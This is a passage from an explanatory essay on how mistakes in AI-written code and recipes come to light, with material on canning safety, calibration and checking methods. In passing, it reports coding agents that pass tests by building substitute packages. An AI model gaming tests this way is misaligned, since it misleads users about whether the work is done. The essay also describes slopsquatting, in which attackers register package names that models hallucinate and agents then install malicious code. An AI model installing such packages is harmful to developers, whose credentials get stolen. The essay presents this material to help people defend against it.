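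An invented name doesn't always cause an error either. Some Python functions accept any extra named settings and ignore the ones they don't use. If `tidefetch.load` worked this way, the call with `timeout=10` would run, but with no time limit. Python also looks up a function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in code that handles a rare failure can go unnoticed for months.

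Automated tests catch some of these mistakes, but only if someone thought to test for them. When the same model writes a program and its tests, both can contain the same error. Suppose `tidefetch` returns tide heights in metres and the model treats them as feet. It will probably write the test in feet too, so the program passes and reports a 4-metre tide as 4 feet instead of about 13. Agents can also pass a test without solving the problem, as they did in Matter's study by building substitutes for missing packages.

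### When an invented package installs

Invented package names are the most serious exception to Willison's argument. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. If models keep suggesting a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register its name and publish harmful code there. The install command then works, and the package can steal passwords and access keys. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

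Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) warn in *Package Hallucinations* that checking names against the registry doesn't stop an attacker from registering a package name that a model invented. Once the name is registered, a tool that compares suggestions with the list of published packages will approve it. The attacker can also write convincing documentation, which may fool a developer who looks further. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the developer at least learns that something is wrong.

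A package can install successfully and still be the wrong one, even when no attacker is involved. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of `tabula-py`, a Python tool for extracting tables from PDF files. A model may instead suggest `tabula`, which exists but only formats tables as plain text and has had no new version since 2012. Schipper also looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI.

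*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found many more such names in the output of coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its classifier flagged 179 package suggestions as hallucinated, but about half of those names existed on PyPI and were flagged because their registry details looked suspicious. Some were near misses, such as `skimage` for `scikit-image`. But the flagged names also included `taskgraph`, which belongs to a Mozilla project, so a flag doesn't prove that a package is wrong or harmful.

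### How often attackers have used invented names

Churilov checked 2,282 package names that five models had invented in April 2026. By early November, people had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 others, so more of them may have contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the study began, even though the registries had removed it.

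The risk from a single answer is small. If 3% of answers contain an invented package name, and someone has since registered 1% of those names, about 3 answers in 10,000 point to a registered package. Some of these packages are harmless, because researchers and defenders also reserve names. But a sensible attacker would choose the names that models repeat most often, which would raise the risk above this estimate.

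Publishing lists of invented names could in principle make matters worse by prompting people to register them. Churilov's list of names shared by all five models was accidentally public for six months, and someone registered one of its 104 names, the same rate as for unpublished names. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

Reports of individual cases usually leave something unproven. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes a harmless experiment from early 2024. Models kept suggesting a nonexistent Python package called `huggingface-cli`, so Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security published an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

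In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced another name, `react-codeshift`, through instruction files for coding agents. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared in October 2025 in a batch of 47 AI-written files, and people copied it into 237 projects on GitHub. Eriksen registered it in January 2026 as a harmless placeholder. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which is normal because automatic scanners fetch new packages. After that, it was downloaded one to four times a day. Eriksen attributes these later downloads to agents carrying out the instructions, which is plausible, but download counts alone can't confirm it.

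The npm package `unused-imports` did contain malware. Its name is a shortened form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, which is a real package. npm has placed `unused-imports` under a security hold, but it still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suspects slopsquatting but acknowledges there is no proof of the attacker's intent. Durnas and Eriksen both write for Aikido, a company that sells protection against malicious packages.

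The largest suspected case is PhantomRaven, a set of 126 malicious npm packages that the security company Koi reported in October 2025. The packages stole developers' credentials, and Koi says they used names that models hallucinate. They were downloaded more than 86,000 times, or about 680 times each, though scanners probably account for some of those downloads. The following March, Misal and Raj (2026) of Endor Labs, another security company, described 88 more packages. A known security researcher had allegedly made them, but Endor Labs still classes them as malware because they collected far more information than a simple test would need.

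Reading documentation doesn't remove the risk. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports a study of 8,265 files that large companies publish to help AI agents use their websites and products. The researchers found that 120 of the files, each on a different site, referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The server's records showed that coding agents were involved. A model may not have invented these names, since they came from the companies' own documentation. An agent that never hallucinated could still have installed the packages by copying the names correctly.

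### Soup, cake and canned beans

Mistakes in cooking also differ in how soon they show. A cook can taste a bland soup, add salt or lemon, and taste it again, much as a programmer reruns a corrected program. Each taste uses only a spoonful, so flavour is easy to check. But tasting won't reveal an allergen to someone who isn't allergic to it.

The batter for a vegan, gluten-free sponge from a faulty recipe may look normal, and by the time the centre sinks, the cook has already used the ingredients. The cause is also hard to identify, since too much liquid, a weak binder or too short a bake can each leave a sunken centre. The cook has to guess which detail was wrong and bake another cake, whereas when Python rejects a parameter, the error message includes the parameter's name and the line of code.

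A mistake in home canning may give no warning. Spores of the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* survive boiling, and in a sealed jar of low-acid food they can grow and produce the toxin that causes botulism. The toxin has no taste or smell, and the jar may look normal. Symptoms usually begin a day or so after the meal. Botulism is rare, so a cook can use an unsafe method for years without harm and conclude that it is safe.

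Penn State Extension's *The Science of Home Food Preservation* explains that low-acid foods must reach 240 °F (116 °C) to kill the spores. These foods have a pH above 4.6 and include meat, poultry and most vegetables. Water boils at 212 °F at sea level, so the jars need a pressure canner, because boiling them longer in an ordinary pot won't make them hot enough.

A cook has no practical way to tell whether the middle of a sealed jar stayed hot enough for long enough, so food scientists measure it in a laboratory. Penn State Extension lists 13 factors that they measure or standardise, including acidity, jar size, the size of the pieces and the space under the lid. These factors affect one another. A thicker sauce or larger pieces slow the heat, so the tested time may no longer be enough. Cooks therefore shouldn't alter a tested recipe unless it allows the change. Salt is an exception, because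 in these recipes it is only for taste. Extra vegetables are also fine if the cook adds them when serving.

This makes canning a poor subject for a model that combines details from different recipes, as Google's summary may have done with the Christmas cake. A processing time for small jars could end up in a recipe for large ones, and the result would still read well. Oklahoma State University Extension's *Trust the Science and Preserve Food with Confidence* (2026) warns that AI-generated preserving recipes can look reliable but be unsafe. It adds that older family recipes may not meet current safety advice. If such recipes are common in the training data, a model can learn outdated methods from them.

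### ChatGPT's food-safety paperwork

Two University of Idaho evaluations tested ChatGPT on documents for food businesses, a different task from writing recipes but one with similar hazards. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?*, Verburg-Hamlett (2024) asked for a hazard analysis for raw milk, a policy on good manufacturing practices and a cleaning procedure for a commercial mixer. Some responses were promising and others fell well short. Verburg-Hamlett concluded that chatbots are flawed but save time for people who know their limits.

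In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (February 2026), Verburg-Hamlett graded three more documents, this time from GPT-4o. Each section was to get one point if it was correct, half a point if it was potentially misleading and zero if it was wrong, though some sections received three quarters of a point.

| Document | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for ingredient suppliers | 5.75 of 7 | 82.1% |
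| Pest-control programme | 7.75 of 9 | 86.1% |
| Internal audit policy | 10.75 of 11 | 97.7% |

The pest-control programme had a critical error: it placed bait stations inside the building, although bait belongs outdoors and indoor monitoring should rely on live traps. That section lost half a point. The section on the pest-control company lost the same amount, mainly because it put the company's details in the policy, which someone would have to revise whenever the contractor changed. The overall score therefore gives a possible contamination hazard the same weight as an administrative nuisance.

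Omissions are even harder to notice. The supplier questionnaire asked whether allergen controls were in place, but not whether the product contained allergens or was made on a production line shared with products that did. A reader without training could easily think the questionnaire was complete. That section lost a quarter of a point for the omission.

One specialist graded one response to each prompt, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The critical error is still a good reason not to judge a safety document by its average score.

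### Feedback compared

Code generally gives faster feedback than cooking, but the type of mistake matters more than whether it occurs in a recipe or a program.

| Mistake | When it shows | Cost of finding out | What can escape notice | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Usually when the line runs | Seconds | Lines that rarely run | Yes |
| Wrong unit in working code | Days or months later, or never | From nothing to serious damage | Anything the tests don't cover | The code, but not always its effects |
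| Malicious package under an invented name | Possibly never | Stolen passwords and keys | The theft itself, since installation succeeds | Only in part, by replacing the passwords and keys |
| Bland soup | At the first taste | A spoonful | Very little about flavour | Usually |
| Collapsed cake | During or after baking | The ingredients and an hour or two | Which detail was wrong | No, but the cook can bake another |
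| Unsafe canned jar | After someone eats from it | Illness or death | The toxin, and the danger in other jars | No |

Feedback is especially valuable when there are many details to get right, because small risks add up. Suppose a recipe or program has 20 critical details, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. If testing reveals a share $c$ of the errors in time to correct them, the chance that no error remains is

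$$\left(1 - 0.02(1 - c)\right)^{20}$$

| Share of errors caught in time | Chance that no error remains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

Catching 90% of the errors has the same effect as raising the model's accuracy on each detail from 98% to 99.8%. A coding agent may catch close to 90% of invented function names, but it could catch a much smaller share of wrong units. A cook who relies on looking and tasting catches almost none of the errors with canned food.

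Errors are rarely independent in practice. A model that doesn't know a library may get several names from that library wrong. More than 67% of programs could then be free of errors, with several errors in each faulty one. This makes visible errors more useful, because a crash over one wrong name gives the programmer a reason to check everything else the model wrote for that library.

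## How users should check a recipe or a piece of code

Checking takes up time that people usually hope to save by asking a model. A user can check every detail, check only the rare or risky ones, or leave most of the checking to software that retrieves documents, runs tests and declines to answer when its confidence is low.

### How much to check

Checking every detail is the safest policy but the least practical. If a recipe has 20 critical details and each takes three minutes to look up, the check takes an hour. If a cook finds a tested recipe that confirms every line, they could have used that recipe from the start.

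Checking only the rare or risky details takes much less effort than checking everything, but the user has to know which details those are. A new cook may not realise that the amount of baking powder matters more than the amount of vanilla. A request can also look more ordinary than it is, such as one for chocolate chip cookies baked in a fan oven.

Checking with software takes the user almost no effort and works well for errors that a machine can detect, such as a wrong parameter name. But retrieval can return a joke about glue, tests can miss a wrong unit, and a malicious package will pass a registry lookup. Software also can't taste a soup or see a cake sink. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Innovation* (2025), a review of AI in the food industry, warns that models have little knowledge of food safety and suggests using them to help with drafts while people adapt the recipes.

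After software has run the checks it can automate, selective checking is the best default for most users. Full checking makes sense for short texts in which an error could be dangerous, such as instructions for canning beans. All of this depends on the quality of the checks, and some popular ones are weak.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The cheapest check is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that only someone on the spot could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, where lower is better:

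$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum if the stated probability was 0.9, but only 0.09 if it was 0.3.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367.

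Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always giving a probability of 25%. That doesn't prove they were overconfident, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. But a calibrated model's expected score is never above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's stated probabilities must have been badly wrong.

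Other evidence is less encouraging about asking a model how confident it is. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which included small models such as Gemma 3 4B, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which prompt wording made a large difference and no way of asking was always best. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have a fairly accurate internal estimate of whether they are right, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it.

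Low stated confidence is therefore a good reason to check a detail, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the check.

### Asking again in a new conversation

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, so users can ask the same question again and compare the answers. They should ask it in a new conversation, because otherwise the first answer would be part of the input and make the same answer more likely. The answer-twice experiment relied on the same idea.

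Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their method targets hallucinations that are arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes from one random draw to the next. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question about ten times.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital.
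3. The software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\ln P(c)$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in the group works about as well. The result, called semantic entropy, is zero when every answer means the same thing.

With the invented oven temperatures from the first section, semantic entropy is about 0.52 for the chocolate chip cookies and 1.55 for the acorn-flour ones. The highest possible value for five temperatures is 1.61, so the answers about acorn flour are close to random.

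Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. The method can raise false alarms. When a model gave a television service's launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the software treated these as different answers.

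Two versions of a whole recipe will differ in many harmless ways, so users need to check long texts one claim at a time. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims and asked a separate question about each one. A cook can do the same by asking only "What oven temperature suits acorn-flour cookies?" in several new conversations.

Asking a model the same question several times works less well for catching errors that follow from an earlier error. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers from small Qwen models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for false claims that came straight after another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. These later false claims were also almost four times as common. Someone who finds one false detail should therefore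 check the details that depend on it, even if the model repeats them consistently.

Later methods are meant to measure semantic entropy with less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes, small programs that estimate it from a model's internal activity, so the model doesn't have to answer ten times. Ordinary users can't use probes on a closed assistant because they can't access its internal activity.

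### Errors that come back every time

Asking again can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a model always gives 350 °F for cookies in a fan oven that needs 325 °F, the semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and always repeats its right answers. Of its 20 errors, 10 change from one attempt to the next and 10 stay the same. Discarding every answer that changes leaves 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. Asking a hundred more times won't reduce it further.

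*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting consistent ones. Scores can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, while these wrong ones never do. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones.

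How often a model repeats the same error across attempts depends on the model and the task. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical across ten attempts. Invented package names were repeated in every attempt far more often.

On difficult questions, getting the same answer repeatedly from a model can be almost no evidence that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a university course. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time overall, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its 50 attempts agreed. Agreement was a better sign of accuracy for smaller models and for competition mathematics, where answers can vary more widely. Participants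 wrote their own prompts, which may have affected the results, but in a smaller rerun with a fixed prompt, GPT-4.1 also agreed with itself more than a smaller version did and was no more accurate.

Models that reason before answering are more reliable, but asking them again is less likely to reveal the errors that remain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, typically by 13 percentage points.

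### Asking a different model

A different model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to the probabilities a second model assigned. On a broad knowledge test, this measure detected the first model's errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did in 12 of 15 pairs of models.

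Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

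These figures differ partly because the 60% and 87% leave out every question the other model got right, whereas the 9.6% includes them. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, so some matches happen by chance. It is therefore worth asking a second model, particularly one from another company, but its agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that models with similar training data may agree on the same error. For example, five models all invented the same 104 package names.

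### Using a tested source or running the code

A tested source is a better check because its details come from someone who baked the cake or wrote the library, not from the model. No one seems to have measured how many errors cooks catch this way. For code, the experiments with documentation show how much a correct source can help, at least when it describes the right function.

A source used for checking has to be independent. A link under an AI answer is useful only if the user opens it and finds the detail there. Even then, the page may contain an AI-generated recipe. Two good bakers may use different temperatures, so one recipe can't prove another wrong. It is better to compare the recipe with two or three others and look for a value outside their range.

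Ottoborgo and colleagues recommend checking recipes against trusted culinary sources, and suggest that software check for allergens, implausible times and temperatures, and ingredients that don't match the steps. A cook can check the last two by eye in a minute. This would catch an oven set to 550 °F, or flaxseed that is listed but never used. It wouldn't catch 350 °F for the acorn-flour cookies, because that is a normal temperature for other cookies.

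Running the code is the strongest check for invented names and the easiest one for a programmer, but it has the gaps listed in the previous section's table.

### What cooks and programmers do

People seem to be more careful with unusual recipes, though perhaps not careful enough. In *Would You Trust an AI Chef?*, 201 people in the UK rated recipes for a Negroni, a white Negroni, a lasagne Bolognese and a lasagne with tomato jam and bacon. The researchers found the recipes online and showed the same four to two groups, telling one group that they came from a cookbook and the other that AI had generated them.

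The AI label reduced trust only in the two innovative recipes, which is sensible if models make more errors on rare dishes. However, it had no significant effect on how willing people were to use the recipes. The study measured reactions to a label, so it can't show whether people notice a bad recipe. It also used only four recipes, and nobody cooked them.

Fluent explanations make errors harder to notice. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' normal explanations, people scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, only slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task.

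Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgement. Their judgements scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and their judgements became more accurate when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, so an experienced baker might do better with a cake recipe. For other users, an explanation of why flaxseed replaces eggs is not evidence that the quantity is right.

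Programmers say they are cautious. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people described how far they trust the output of AI tools.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify it | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

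Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports a rise to 87%, from 31% a year earlier. Much of that rise probably comes from the choice of answers. The 2025 survey asked whether developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 33% said they did, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Someone who trusts only what they can verify might well have said no.

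Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that 67% of developers who build with AI use it to write code in areas they know, where they are best able to spot errors, while 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. These answers are self-reported, and no one was observed checking code. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, notes that the 2025 survey recruited mostly through Stack Overflow's own channels, so the site's most active users were more likely to take part.

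### Checking an adapted recipe

Suppose a cook asks a model for a vegan sponge cake for a guest with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten. The model returns the invented recipe below. The cook marks the details that could ruin the cake or harm the guest, and chooses a source to check each one against.

| Line in the recipe | Source to check | What the cook finds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the oven to 350 °F (180 °C) | The flour maker's own cake recipe and the oven manual | The temperature is normal, but a fan oven needs a lower one |
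| Mix 200 g gluten-free flour with 160 g sugar | The flour packet | This blend contains no binder, and the recipe doesn't add one |
| Add 2 tsp bicarbonate of soda | Two tested egg-free cakes with a similar weight of flour | Both use 2 tsp baking powder and far less bicarbonate |
| Stir in 160 g oil, 200 ml oat milk, 2 tbsp ground flaxseed and 1 tbsp vinegar | The labels on every packet | The oat milk isn't labelled gluten-free |
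| Bake for 25 minutes | A tested vegan, gluten-free cake in the same size of tin | The tested cake takes 40 minutes |

The most serious baking error is the two teaspoons of bicarbonate. The model seems to have combined the two teaspoons of baking powder in a standard sponge with the bicarbonate and vinegar in many vegan ones. A tablespoon of ordinary vinegar neutralises only about a gram of bicarbonate (roughly a quarter of a teaspoon), so most of it would be left unreacted and the cake would taste of soap.

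The oat milk matters more, because it could make the guest ill. Oats often pick up gluten from wheat or barley in the field or the mill. The cook can't tell from a recipe alone whether a cake is safe for someone with coeliac disease, since that depends on the products the cook buys. The cook should read every label, including the one on the baking powder, and ask the guest about other allergies.

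The baking time needs less research, because the cook can test the centre with a skewer at 25 minutes and keep baking until the skewer comes out clean. The amount of sugar can stay as it is, because the cake will still be fine if it is slightly less sweet. If no tested recipe is similar enough to this one, baking a quarter of the batter first would limit the loss.

### Checking a short program

A sailor wants to know whether a harbour entrance will be deep enough for a boat. A model writes this program with the imaginary library `tidefetch`:

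```python
import tidefetch

def deep_enough(station, charted_depth_ft, needed_ft):
    tides = tidefetch.load(station, max_wait=10)
    lowest = min(t.height for t in tides)
    return charted_depth_ft + lowest >= needed_ft
```

The sailor should check the package first, because installing the wrong one can do harm before the program runs. He or she should copy the install command from a source outside the conversation, such as the developer's project page, and check that the registry entry links back to the same project. A low download count is little reason for suspicion if the library has only a handful of users, and the existence of a package with the right name doesn't show that it is the right package.

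The user next checks the documentation for the installed version and confirms that `load` accepts `max_wait` and that the limit is in seconds. The documentation also gives `height` in metres, but the program adds it to a depth in feet. The program would still run without an error message.

Tide tables measure height from a reference level near the usual low tide, so an unusually low tide has a negative height. A sailor can test whether a program that calculates water depth handles this edge case by working out the right depth by hand for a charted depth of 4 feet and comparing it with the program's figure.

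| Lowest tide | Boat needs | Correct depth | Program's depth | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 5 ft | 5.6 ft | 4.5 ft | No, although the boat would clear |
| −0.5 m | 3 ft | 2.4 ft | 3.5 ft | Yes, although the boat would run aground |
| No data | 3 ft | Unknown | None | The program stops with an error |

On most days the mistake makes the program too cautious, so the sailor might use it for weeks without noticing. It is dangerous only when the tide is below the reference level. Multiplying `lowest` by 3.28 fixes it. The expected depths have to come from a published tide table and a calculator, not from the model that wrote the program. An empty result is less dangerous because Python's `min` stops the program before it can return "yes".

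The sailor should then read the code for assumptions that these tests don't cover. The chart and the library may use different reference levels. The forecast may not include the hour of the crossing, or may use another time zone. Wind and air pressure can lower the water below the forecast level, and sand may have moved since the chart was surveyed. The program could pass every test despite these problems, so the sailor should add a safety margin and consult someone who knows the harbour.

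### A rule of thumb

A user should check a detail when the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is greater than the cost of the check:

$$p \times u \times H > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the detail is wrong, which is usually higher for rare material. $u$ is the chance that the user would notice the error too late, $H$ is the harm it would then do, and $C$ is the effort of checking. The formula applies only if the check would catch the error. The figures below are invented, with $H$ and $C$ in minutes of lost time.

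| Detail | $p$ | $u$ | $H$ | Expected loss | $C$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herb for a garnish | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 | Skip |
| Parameter name in a rare library | 0.40 | 0.05 | 60 | 1.2 | 5 | Run the code and see |
| Bicarbonate in an adapted cake | 0.15 | 0.90 | 120 | 16 | 5 | Check |
| Unit of a value in a rare library | 0.10 | 0.90 | 600 | 54 | 5 | Check |

The parameter name is the detail most likely to be wrong, but it is hardly worth looking up because an error would be obvious immediately. When an error could seriously hurt someone, as with an allergen or the time in a pressure canner, $H$ is so large that the user should always check the detail, even if the recipe looks familiar.

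Users won't calculate this in everyday use. A practical rule is to look up any unusual detail where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, and anything dangerous even if it seems ordinary.

The rule fails when the user misjudges $p$. A request for ordinary cookies in a fan oven looks common, so the cook may not think to check the temperature. The rule also fails for omissions, because a reader checking a recipe line by line can't mark a missing binder or allergen warning. Comparing the whole recipe with a tested one helps to find omissions, as comparing with the flour packet did for the sponge.

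Rare recipes and little-used libraries need the most checking but have the fewest sources to check against. There may be no tested recipe for acorn-flour cookies, and the documentation of `tidefetch` may not mention units. The cook can bake a single cookie first, and the programmer can read the library's source code or compare its output with an official tide table. A cook can't check home canning with a trial batch, so without a tested recipe they should freeze the beans instead.
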